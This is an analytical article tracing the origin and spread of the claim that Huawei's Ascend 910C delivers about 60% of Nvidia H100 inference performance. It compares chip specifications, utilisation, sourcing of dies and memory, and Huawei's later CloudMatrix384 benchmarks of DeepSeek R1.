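# The claim that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance

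## The two chips and the ways to compare them

In early February 2025, a claim spread online that Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip, delivers about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100. Inference means running a trained AI model to answer prompts. The people who relayed the claim credited it to researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but did not say which model, number format or speed target it applied to.

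The 60% figure mattered because US export controls kept the H100 out of China. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800 and the H20, weaker versions trimmed to fit under the control thresholds. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence even for the H20. Anyone forecasting Chinese AI therefore needed to know how good the domestic substitute was. Matching three H100s would take five 910Cs if each reached 60% of an H100's performance, or ten if each reached 30%.

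### The hardware

Chipmakers quote a peak rate in TFLOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second, which a chip would reach if its circuits never idled. The rate depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 and INT8 in eight, and halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. (For INT8, which handles whole numbers, engineers write TOPS instead.)

The H100 dates from 2022. For its SXM version, the usual one in large servers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8 or INT8. According to a footnote in an H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), these figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half of the model's numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary language models rarely have such zeros, so the figures to use are half those listed, about 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8 or INT8. The chip has 80 GB of memory,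 which it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s).

Huawei built the 910C by putting two compute dies, each a separate piece of silicon, into one package. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe two identical dies that share eight stacks of memory. The paper comes from engineers at Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, who call the chip "Ascend 910". Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, and *SMC-AI* (2026) both report that each die has 64 GB of memory and reads it at 1.6 TB/s. The package therefore has 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. Zuo and colleagues run each die as a separate device, so in their setup a model larger than 64 GB must be split across the two.

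The dies handle BF16 and INT8 but have no native FP8. Huawei's Eric Xu promised FP8 for the next generation, the Ascend 950, in a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The 910C is only loosely "domestic". Huawei designed it, but most of the dies came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

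Sources disagree about the 910C's peak arithmetic speed. The low estimate, 640 TFLOPS, treats the chip as two of Huawei's earlier 910Bs at 320 each. Such a number can come from estimates like those in XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*, whose analyst saw the 910C as essentially two 910Bs and put the 910B about 25% above the original 910. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) rates the original at 256 TFLOPS, which would put the 910B at 320. On that basis, a 60% result looks like simply the ratio of the 910C's peak to the H100's. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 910B models rated from 280 to 400 TFLOPS in Huawei's technical documents, and its analysis attributes the 320 figure to the fastest version of the original 910.

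The high estimate for the 910C, 800 TFLOPS, comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy. Zuhair reported it in the trade press in *Huawei’s Ascend 910C, China’s Best AI Chip*, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the same figure. Xu's keynote implies slightly less, since 384 chips deliver up to 300,000 TFLOPS, or 781 each. Xue and colleagues list 378.9 TFLOPS per die, or 758 for the chip's two dies, and Blablová and Rahman use 752.

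Much of this spread probably comes from differences in which operations are counted. CSET found that, from the 910B on, Huawei counted the operations of the chip's vector units, which do element-by-element work, along with those of the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic. For what appears to be the same 20-core 910B, CSET gives 313 TFLOPS and Xue and colleagues give 295, a gap of 6%. Raising Xue and colleagues' 910C figure of 758 by 6% gives about 805, so 758 and 800 may well describe the same hardware. The number of active cores could account for the rest of the spread, since Zuo and colleagues count 24 matrix cores per die and Xue and colleagues count 25. Any figure from 750 to 800 TFLOPS is defensible, but 640 is too low.

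The best figure for peak 8-bit performance, about 1,504 TFLOPS (twice 752), is inferred by dividing the raw speeds that Zuo and colleagues report by their speeds per TFLOPS of peak.

### Prefill, decode and batch size

The 60% claim concerned only inference, which is the use of a model after training. Training computes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, and usually requires many chips to work in sync for weeks. Inference only uses those numbers. It also needs less extensive software support, as XPU.pub points out, so a chip can be reasonable for inference but poor for training.

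Inference has two stages that strain different parts of a chip. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory again for each new token. A model with 30 billion parameters in BF16, for example, occupies 60 GB. An H100 can read 60 GB at most 56 times a second, and a 910C, with both dies reading at once, 53 times. For a single user, these are also the maximum decode speeds in tokens per second, and peak arithmetic speed hardly affects them.

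Operators escape this limit by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that each parameter fetched serves all of them. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, and each token needs one multiplication and one addition with it, so the number of operations per byte fetched is roughly the batch size. *SGEMM-cube* puts the point where the H100's limit shifts from memory to arithmetic at about 295 operations per byte (989 TFLOPS divided by 3.35 TB/s). The same division gives 235 to 250 for the 910C. In the simplest case, then, memory limits both chips at batch sizes below about 235, and the 910C could reach 96% of the H100's performance. At batch sizes above about 295, arithmetic limits both, and the 910C could reach at most about 76–81%.

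Larger batches make each user wait longer, though, because the chip is also working for the others. When Zuo and colleagues lowered the maximum delay between tokens on the 910C from 50 to 15 milliseconds, they had to cut the batch from 96 to 8, and throughput (tokens per second per chip) fell by 72%. Two testers with different latency targets can therefore get different performance ratios from the same pair of chips.

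Memory capacity also affects the comparison, because the chip stores both the model's parameters and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every conversation in progress. A 70-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format leaves about 10 GB for the cache on an H100 and 58 GB on a 910C. One 910C could therefore process a much larger batch than one H100 and might well outperform it. An operator with two H100s could split the model between them and remove most of this disadvantage.

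Both companies account for these differences in their chip designs. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has the same peak arithmetic speed but reads memory faster, at 4.8 TB/s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this upgrade as aimed at decode. Xu announced two versions of the Ascend 950 that use the same die, one with cheap memory for prefill and one with faster memory for decode and training.

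### From peak to delivered performance

Delivered performance is peak times utilisation, the share of the peak that a real workload uses. For two chips running the same job in equivalent formats:

910C delivered ÷ H100 delivered = (910C peak ÷ H100 peak) × (910C utilisation ÷ H100 utilisation)

"Peak" here means the peak of the limiting resource. Setting the left side to 60% and dividing by the ratio of peaks gives the last column of the table.

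| Resource | 910C | H100 | Ratio of peaks | 910C utilisation relative to H100, if the result is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic, as two 910Bs at 320 | 640 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 65% | 93% |
| BF16 arithmetic, Heim's estimate | 800 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 81% | 74% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,504 TOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 76% | 79% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 96% | 63% |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 80 GB | 160% | does not apply |

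If 8-bit arithmetic was the limit, a 60% result means the 910C's utilisation was about 79% of the H100's. For example, if the H100 used 70% of its peak, the 910C used 55% of its own. If memory bandwidth was the limit, the 910C's relative utilisation was even lower, because its bandwidth almost matches the H100's but its performance was 40% lower.

Such a loss would come mostly from software. A chip runs a model through kernels, low-level routines for single operations such as matrix multiplication, and engineers have to tune these for each chip. Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, had a twelve-year start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and Blablová and Rahman note that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) had to patch Huawei's add-on for the serving program vLLM in twelve places to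 serve two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices. For one of the models, Yu also switched off two features meant to raise throughput because they did not work correctly with it.

Well-tuned kernels show much smaller gaps. For the attention step of DeepSeek's models, Zuo and colleagues measured 65.4% of peak arithmetic on a 910C die against 66.7% on an H800, and 84.1% of peak bandwidth against 89.6%. Huawei made these measurements itself, on a kernel it had every reason to optimize. But Xue and colleagues, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, also reached 85.5% of peak on large matrix multiplications in FP16 (another 16-bit format), or about 324 TFLOPS per die. The H100 reaches 700 to 750 TFLOPS on large BF16 multiplications, in tests that Blablová and Rahman cite. If both 910C dies can sustain their rate at the same time, the chip reaches 648 TFLOPS, roughly 86–93% of the H100's rate. This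 percentage is rough because the tests were separate and their setups differed. Still, it is hard to explain a figure as low as 60% by large matrix multiplications alone. The shortfall would have to come from other kernels, communication between chips, scheduling, or software that was less mature in early 2025.

Utilisation figures can overstate how much useful work a chip is doing. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled the kernels of four models on an H100 NVL. The main matrix kernels kept the chip's pipelines 73–97% busy in prefill, but only 6.5–12.7% busy in decode with batches of one to eight. With a batch of 32, the decode figure for one model rose to about 72%, but half of each block that the hardware multiplied held no real tokens. The NVL is also a different version of the H100, with 835 dense BF16 TFLOPS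 and 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A 910C at 752 TFLOPS has 90% of the NVL's arithmetic throughput but only 82% of its bandwidth.

Number formats can change the ratio more than any of this. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in FP8, which the H100 runs natively. If a tester converted one of these models to INT8 for the 910C, the 76% ratio in the table would apply. If the tester instead ran it in BF16 on the 910C and FP8 on the H100, the comparison would be between 752 and 1,979 TFLOPS, or 38%, and the 910C would also have to fetch twice as many bytes per parameter. To reach 60% in a test like this that was limited by arithmetic, the 910C would have to achieve a fraction of its peak about 1.6 times as high as the H100 did.

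The 60% could be relative to the H100's theoretical peak or to its performance in practice. Blablová and Rahman use the theoretical peak of 989 TFLOPS, which puts the 910C at about 593 TFLOPS, or about 80% of its own peak. If the claim instead refers to what an H100 delivers in practice, and that is 700–750 TFLOPS, the 910C would have reached only 420–450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of its peak. That would leave a good deal of room for better software to improve its performance, whereas the first reading has the chip already running close to its limits.

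## How the 60% figure arose and spread, from February 2025

Whoever first gave the 60% figure did not say whether it referred to the H100's theoretical peak or to its performance in practice. The figure reached the press through several intermediaries, soon after a separate claim in late January 2025 that DeepSeek was already running its models on the 910C.

### DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips

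On January 27, Nvidia's share price plunged as investors reacted to R1, DeepSeek's new reasoning model. The same day, Huawei announced free access to a distilled R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate the original) on its cloud platform, ModelArts Studio. According to Connatser's *Huawei adds DeepSeek optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, Huawei called this version "Ascend-adapted" but did not say which Ascend chips it ran on.

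A day later, an AI enthusiast named Alexander Doria posted that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800 but was running inference on the 910C. Two hardware news articles, TechPowerUp's *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs* (2025) and Zuhair's *DeepSeek R1 Is Reportedly Running Inference On Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chips* for Wccftech, repeated the claim with no evidence beyond his post. A reader commented under the TechPowerUp article that the picture Doria's post relied on covered only the distilled models, some small enough for a smartphone. If that is right, Doria may have mistaken Huawei's cloud offering for DeepSeek's own service. Within days, however, TechPowerUp cited its own report and stated as fact that DeepSeek served its chat app on the 910C.

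There was better evidence that other companies ran DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips. In early February, Huawei's cloud unit and SiliconFlow began offering the V3 and R1 models. In *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models*, Jiang quotes Huawei Cloud's claim that performance matched that of "global premium" GPUs. A cloud provider can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the claim could be true even if a 910C is much slower than an H100. The chips may not even have been 910Cs, since TechPowerUp reported that SiliconFlow's service ran on the older 910B.

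XPU.pub called the reports about DeepSeek's own use of the 910C "thinly sourced" and noted that Huawei, like Microsoft and others, had ported the openly available model independently. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) reported that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware, which doesn't rule out some use of Ascend chips. DeepSeek's engineers could well have had 910Cs to try in early 2025, but Doria's post is weak evidence that they did.

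### Jin's post

The 60% figure reached the press through Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of Hyperbolic, an AI computing infrastructure company. Many reports wrongly described Jin as a DeepSeek researcher. In a profile, Hyperbolic (2024) credited Jin with leading Relax, part of the open-source compiler project Apache TVM. Such compilers translate AI models into code for different chips, so Jin was well qualified to judge a claim about Huawei's hardware. But Jin seems to have been passing on other people's findings.

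Connatser quotes Jin's post on X, in which Jin wrote that the 910C "achieves 60% of the H100's performance from developers experience". The post probably dates from within days of Huawei's announcement. The quotation doesn't mention DeepSeek or a test, and "experience" could mean anything from a careful benchmark to an engineer's general impression of the chip. Jin may have named DeepSeek's researchers elsewhere in the post, or someone may have added the attribution to them later.

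Jin went on: "With hand-written CUNN kernels and optimizations, the performance is higher." CUNN is almost certainly a slip for CANN, Huawei's software layer. This sentence suggests that the 60% described the chip with its ordinary software, and that somebody had already done better by tuning the kernels. It therefore fits better with a 910C that was using only a modest share of its peak than with one already close to its limits. Jin gave no figure for the tuned version. (Huawei and SiliconFlow later reported that their tuned 910C system beat the H800 on R1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*.)

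### How the wording changed

AGI Hunt, a WeChat account, then published an article about the 910C, which can be reconstructed only from the outlets that cited it. In early February, Zuhair covered the claim for Wccftech in *Huawei's Upcoming Ascend 910C AI Chip Could Trigger Another Market Sell-Off*. Anton Shilov wrote the main English version, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, for Tom's Hardware. The market research firm TrendForce cited both sites and AGI Hunt in *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei's Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100's Inference*. Qi cited AGI Hunt directly in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Other versions include DevX's *DeepSeek highlights potential of Huawei Ascend 910C* and a forum post by Rahul S, *Huawei Ascend 910C offers 60% of Nvidia H100 performance*, which summarises a report from the site Huawei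 Central.

| Account | Source given for the figure | Description of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Connatser, quoting Jin | "developers experience" | 60%, and higher with hand-written kernels |
| Zuhair | Chinese media | "60% equivalence"; "pretty close" to the H100 in the headline |
| Tom's Hardware | "testing by DeepSeek" | 60%, with room for improvement |
| TrendForce | DeepSeek's researchers, "after they tested Huawei's chips" | 60%, "strong inference results" |
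| Qi | "the startup's research" | "up to 60 percent" |
| DevX | "recent findings by DeepSeek" | 60% |
| Rahul S | the DeepSeek team, which "reportedly verified" it | 60%, "unexpectedly good" |

The most damaging mistake was probably Shilov's phrase "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin", which TrendForce repeated. It made a second-hand remark look like a statement from the company that had supposedly run the test. Connatser, writing for the same site as Shilov, had introduced Jin only as an AI industry figure. None of these accounts names a DeepSeek employee.

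Smaller changes also altered the meaning. Jin wrote that performance "is" higher with hand-written kernels, but Shilov wrote that such work "could" improve it. The Standard's "up to" made 60% a maximum, although Jin's wording makes it closer to a minimum. In a longer version of Qi's article, the chip reaches 60% in "reasoning tasks". This is probably a translation error, because the Chinese word *tuili* means both inference and reasoning, but a reader could easily think it refers to reasoning models like R1.

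The misspelling "CUNN" appears in Jin's post, Shilov's article, DevX's version and the forum post. Four writers with their own contacts at DeepSeek or Huawei would hardly have made the same mistake, so their accounts very likely come from a single text. The number of outlets that carried the figure therefore adds almost nothing to its credibility.

### The other claims, and the missing details

Besides the 60% figure and the remark about kernels, the reports made two claims about using Huawei's chips. The first was that DeepSeek had supported Ascend from day one and that developers could convert code from CUDA with a single line. Shilov tied this to DeepSeek's repository for PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models. A one-line switch is plausible for a model built entirely from PyTorch's standard operations, because Huawei can supply its own kernel for each operation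 and redirect the calls. But the switch cannot translate handwritten kernels for Nvidia's chips, which fast serving programs depend on. Yu's twelve patches to get two models running on Ascend devices better indicate the work involved in serving a large model.

The second claim concerned training. According to Shilov, Jin saw long-term training reliability as a critical weakness of Chinese chips, and the article attributed this to the two decades Nvidia had spent integrating its hardware and software. Because the chips in a training run work in sync, one fault can stop all of them. In inference, a fault usually affects only the requests on one machine, and the operator can send those to another. Connatser reports Jin as saying that the 910C could also be used for training. The two statements are compatible, but readers who saw only one would get quite a different impression of the chip from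 those who saw only the other.

None of the reports specified the model, batch size, number format, latency target, number of chips or software version behind the 60% figure. Rahul S wrote of performance "in DeepSeek AI models" but did not say whether these were full or distilled versions.

The full R1 and its distilled versions differ so much in size and hardware needs that little can be inferred about one from a result for the other. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, or 671 GB in an 8-bit format, so it needs at least six 910Cs or nine H100s before counting any KV cache. Its performance then depends partly on the links between the chips. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB in BF16 and fits on one H100. It would fill the memory of one 910C die, so the tester would have to split it across both dies.

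The source of the H100 baseline is also unclear. Chinese buyers were barred from buying the H100, and DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on H800s. Its engineers could have tested an H800 instead, which would be reasonable for a single-chip comparison because the H800 differs mainly in its slower links to other chips. They could also have used published H100 results, which were obtained with someone else's software and settings. A mismatch in software or settings could easily move the ratio by ten percentage points or more.

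### Whether anyone measured it

XPU.pub attributed the figure to "since-deleted DeepSeek reports" and said details were unavailable. The deleted material could have been a statement by someone at DeepSeek, Jin's post or the AGI Hunt article. A deletion would be weak evidence against the number, because DeepSeek's staff had good reason at the time to avoid public comparisons with an H100, even accurate ones. TrendForce's article mentions a Bloomberg report that the White House and the FBI were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips illegally through third parties in Singapore.

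XPU.pub also said that 60% is in line with the ratio of the two chips' peak BF16 speeds. This is true only if the 910C's peak is 640 TFLOPS, the low estimate, and both chips ran at 16-bit precision. With the better-supported estimate of 750 to 800 TFLOPS, the ratio is well above 60%.

A close match between 60% and the ratio of the two chips' specifications would make the figure plausible, since a chip with those specifications and decent software might well reach about 60% of the H100's inference performance. But it would be weak evidence that anyone had measured this, because anyone could have calculated the same figure from two data sheets without testing a 910C.

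Two details suggest that someone ran a workload on the chip. One is the remark about kernels, because better code would not raise a ratio calculated from data sheets. The other is the description of the result as better than expected, which would be odd for a number calculated from specifications. Both details came through the same chain of sources as the figure itself, so they are weak support. On balance, the 60% looks like a rounded impression from using the chip on an unrecorded workload.

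### Who made the dies

Several of the February articles treated the figure as a sign of progress in Chinese chipmaking. Shilov saw rapid progress despite sanctions and a lack of access to TSMC's best technology, and wrote that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made the 910C's compute die on its second-generation 7-nanometre process. Zuhair relayed a claim that the chip was a complete "in-house" product.

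By contrast, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that this stockpile sustained its production through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its output. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis puts shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments would need roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, although some dies came from SMIC.

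Much of the memory was foreign too. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory that China had obtained, mostly from Samsung. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. So the chip behind the 60% remark probably combined Taiwanese dies with Korean memory. Zuhair's article on Lennart Heim's analysis names both TSMC and SMIC as manufacturers.

Where the dies were made doesn't change whether the chip reached 60%, but it makes the result mostly evidence of Huawei's design and software, and only to a small extent of SMIC's manufacturing. It also affects how far anyone can extrapolate from the result, because five 910Cs can replace three H100s only if Huawei can keep making them. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of TSMC dies to run out within nine months of September 2025, and imported memory to run short even sooner.

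The February reports were also unreliable on the chip's design. In *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Tom's Hardware admitted "We were wrong" about how Huawei had built the 910C, and put the chip's peak at 780 BF16 TFLOPS.

### Later uses of the figure

In the following months, businesspeople cited the figure in their arguments. Yao Xin, chief executive of the Chinese cloud company PPIO, told the technology outlet QbitAI that Nvidia's monopoly would weaken as inference chips flourished. He cited the 60% figure as the "test results" of DeepSeek researchers. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, featured the QbitAI article in ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*. Ding told readers to keep Yao's biases in mind and added that some people comparing Chinese and Nvidia chips do not specify whether they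 used the full DeepSeek model or a distilled one.

The QbitAI article also puts Nvidia's H20 at only a tenth of the H100's performance, yet calls it more than sufficient for inference because of its memory bandwidth. The tenth presumably refers to peak arithmetic, while Yao's 60% refers to inference, so a reader who compared them could wrongly conclude that the 910C was six times as good as an H20.

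In April 2025, TrendForce's *Decoding Huawei's DeepSeek All-in-One Machine*, about a server that Huawei sold with DeepSeek's models installed, gave a wider range. Citing Chinese-language media, it put the 910C at up to 320 TFLOPS in FP16 and "60-70%" of the H100's performance. These figures are inconsistent, since 320 is only 32% of the H100's 989. Two dies at 320 each would give 65%, so the 320 figure is probably for one die and the percentage for the whole chip. The article also cited Reuters for the claim that the 910C matches the H100. It gave the same "60–70%" as the cost saving over an H100 system, so one range may have been copied from the other.

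Analysts made the number look more exact than it was. If Jin's "60%" was a rounded impression of anything from 55% to 65%, Blablová and Rahman's estimate of 593 TFLOPS should be a range from 544 to 643 TFLOPS.

By June 2026, the figure was being repeated without its qualifications. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, Luke James wrote that the 910C "returned roughly 60%" of the H100's inference performance "in earlier DeepSeek testing". James also recounted DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Ascend chips for its planned R2 model, which bore out the early warning about training. He criticised the new claim from Shenzhen for lacking benchmarks or any comparison with Nvidia hardware, but did not note that the 60% figure lacked the same details. By then, Huawei and SiliconFlow had published measurements of the 910C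 that did specify the model, batch size and latency limit.

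## Huawei's published measurements of June 2025

In June 2025, Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow released the CloudMatrix384 paper, which gave most of the details missing from the February reports. On DeepSeek's full R1 model, one 910C processed about 90% as many tokens per second as one H100. The engineers tested the 910C themselves but took the H100 figures from other people's work, and the H100's decode figure was partly simulated.

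### The experiment

Zuo and colleagues ran R1 in INT8 on 256 of the 384 chips in one CloudMatrix384. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. This reduces computation but adds traffic between chips, because the experts are on different chips. In each of these layers, the system sends every token's data to the chips that hold its experts ("dispatch") and then collects the results ("combine").

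The engineers used 160 chips for decode, with one expert on each of their 320 dies, and the other 96 for prefill, in six groups of 16. They measured the two stages separately and compared the results with published figures for the H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program, and the H800 running DeepSeek's own software.

Converting R1 from FP8 to INT8 could have made its answers worse, which would have made the speeds not comparable. INT8 has only 256 evenly spaced values, so engineers scale each group of numbers to fit. One unusually large number makes the steps coarser for its whole group. SiliconFlow's method evens out such outliers and leaves the most sensitive operations in 16 or 32 bits. On 16 benchmarks, the INT8 version scored lower than DeepSeek's own online service on 11 and higher on five. The largest drop was 0.73 percentage points, on a Chinese question-answering test,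 and the INT8 version's average was slightly higher. The conversion seems to have barely reduced quality, although none of the 16 tests involves very long documents.

### Throughput per chip

All figures in the table are tokens per second per chip. The prefill tests on the 910C and H100 used 4,096-token prompts and batches of 16,384 tokens per chip.

| Stage | 910C | Nvidia chip | Source of the Nvidia figure | 910C ÷ Nvidia |
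|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 | H100, SGLang | 90% |
| Prefill, ideal load balance | 6,688 | 7,417 | H100, SGLang | 90% |
| Prefill | 5,655 | 4,026 | H800, DeepSeek in production | 140% |
| Prefill, ideal load balance | 6,688 | 7,839 | H800, DeepSeek profiling run | 85% |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | H100, SGLang | 89% |
| Decode | 1,943 | 1,850 | H800, DeepSeek in production | 105% |
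| Decode | 1,943 | 2,325 | H800, DeepSeek profiling run | 84% |

The "ideal load balance" rows project how each system would perform if every chip had the same amount of work. In practice, some experts are used more than others, and the other chips have to wait for those holding the busiest ones. The projections are about 18% above the measured results for both systems, so using them hardly changes the ratio between the two.

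The 910C is ahead only in the two rows with DeepSeek's production figures. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives 73,700 input and 14,800 output tokens per second for a server with eight H800s, averaged over its live service. Zuo and colleagues fairly removed the 56.3% of input tokens that DeepSeek had served from its cache. But a live service has to handle uneven demand and requests of every length, while the 910C ran a controlled test. DeepSeek's profiling run is the better comparison, and its prefill was almost twice as fast as in production. Zuo and colleagues suspected that the profiling run had near-ideal load balance. If it didn't, the right 910C figure to compare with it is 5,655, and the ratio falls to 72%.

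### Why the paper could report beating Nvidia

Zuo and colleagues acknowledged that the H100 had higher raw throughput than the 910C, but claimed that the 910C beat it on "compute efficiency", which is throughput divided by the chip's peak 8-bit speed. In decode, the 910C achieved 1.29 tokens per second per TFLOPS and the H100 achieved 1.10. In prefill with ideal load balance, the figures were 4.45 and 3.75.

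On this measure the 910C is 17–19% ahead, because it has 76% of the H100's peak but delivers about 90% of its throughput. This is evidence of good software and a good network, but it doesn't make the 910C the faster chip. A chip with half the 910C's peak and the same throughput would score twice as high without being any faster for customers.

The measure also suits decode less well than prefill, because memory bandwidth often limits decode and the 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as the H100. Dividing the decode figures by bandwidth instead gives 607 tokens per second per TB/s for the 910C and 648 for the H100, which puts the H100 7% ahead.

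Several accounts of the paper lost this distinction. Tom's Hardware reported that the system had outpaced the H100, and also described SGLang as Nvidia's framework. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* cited the raw figures of 6,688 and 1,943 and called them better than the H100's on similar loads, although the paper's own tables list 7,417 and 2,172 for the H100. Chang and Li's DIGITIMES article, *Huawei's benchmarks show CloudMatrix 384 helps put Ascend chips ahead*, said Huawei had beaten the H800, but for raw throughput that is true only of the production figures.

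### How fair the comparison is

Huawei sells the CloudMatrix384 and SiliconFlow sells access to models running on Ascend chips, so both had reason to tune the 910C as far as they could. Tom's Hardware quotes a Huawei scientist as saying that the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips. The authors did not rerun the H100 baselines, so nobody made the same effort to tune the H100.

The H100 figures come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which SGLang's developers posted in May 2025. They ran DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, on 12 servers with eight H100s each, and reported throughput per server. Dividing by eight gives the figures in the table. They named prefill as the next thing to improve. It clearly had room to improve, since DeepSeek's profiling run got 25% more prefill throughput from an H800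 than they got from an H100.

The decode baseline is weaker because SGLang's developers had to simulate part of it. Both results rely on multi-token prediction, in which a small add-on to the model predicts an extra token at each step and the full model checks it during the next step. SGLang could not yet combine this with the rest of the setup, so its developers doubled the batch, halved the length of the stored conversations, and inserted dummy kernels to make the attention step as slow as in DeepSeek's profile. They also assumed that 70% of the predictions would be correct. Zuo and colleagues ran the real mechanism but assumed the same 70%. If the true rate were 60%, each step would produce 1.6 tokens instead of 1.7, and the 910C's throughput would drop from 1,943 to about 1,830. The H100's throughput would fall by the same proportion, so the ratio would not change.

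The latency targets also differed, which probably hurt the 910C's result. The 910C decoded for 96 conversations at a time, with a time per output token of 49.4 milliseconds. The H100 decoded for 128 at about 55.6 milliseconds, although its throughput of 2,172 tokens per second implies 59. On the 910C, raising the batch size from 24 to 96 added about 0.34 milliseconds per extra conversation. If that rate holds, a batch of 128 would take about 60 milliseconds per token and yield about 2,120 tokens per second, or 98% of the H100's figure. This extrapolation is rough, but the difference in latency could explain most of the gap in decode throughput.

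In an actual measurement without multi-token prediction, the H100 produced 2,785 tokens per second with inputs of 2,000 tokens and a batch of 256, at a delay that LMSYS puts at about 100 milliseconds. On prompts of similar length, the 910C produced 2,360 tokens per second at 47 milliseconds with the help of multi-token prediction. That is 85% of the H100's throughput at about half the delay. Zuo and colleagues also tested delay limits of 30 and 15 milliseconds but gave no Nvidia figures for them, so we can infer little from the 90% ratio about services that need very fast replies.

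The number of chips and the network between them favoured the 910C. The decode test used 160 Ascend 910Cs but only 72 H100s. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves fewer on each, so each chip reads fewer parameters per step and has more memory free for conversations. LMSYS found that its expert kernels were 25% slower than DeepSeek's and thought the smaller number of servers might be the reason.

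The CloudMatrix384 network also connects all its chips at nearly the speed of links inside a single server. With the experts spread over 256 devices, a dispatch took 152 microseconds on Huawei's system and 194 on H800s, while a combine took 149 on Huawei's system and 360 on H800s. In a separate test, the engineers stored the results of earlier prompts in shared memory, and fetching them over the fast network instead of the ordinary data-centre network raised prefill throughput by up to 52%. Patel and colleagues had already attributed Huawei's engineering advantage more to the system than to the chip. The 90% figure therefore applies to a 910C inside a CloudMatrix384, and the same chip in a cluster of ordinary servers would probably do worse on a model like R1.

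### Later Nvidia results

Inference on Nvidia GPUs kept getting faster after June 2025. In December 2025, the developers of vLLM reported that DeepSeek's models ran at about 2,200 tokens per second on each H200, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests, because of better kernels and overlapping work. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two ways to distribute the experts' work more evenly, which raised throughput by up to 7% on 16 GPUs of the H100's generation. Such gains a year later suggest that real systems had not reached the ideal balance in the Huawei paper's projections.

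Newer results for the H100 are hard to compare with the 910C's. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists 72 configurations from February 2026, with a best result of 1,376 tokens per second per GPU. It would be meaningless to say that the 910C's 1,943 is 141% of this, because the SemiAnalysis figure counts prompt and answer tokens together, for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Combining LMSYS's prefill and decode rates from May 2025 in the same proportion gives about 5,200 tokens per second, nearly four times the SemiAnalysis figure. Longer prompts explain some of that difference, but most of it probably comes from the number of GPUs, the software and the settings.

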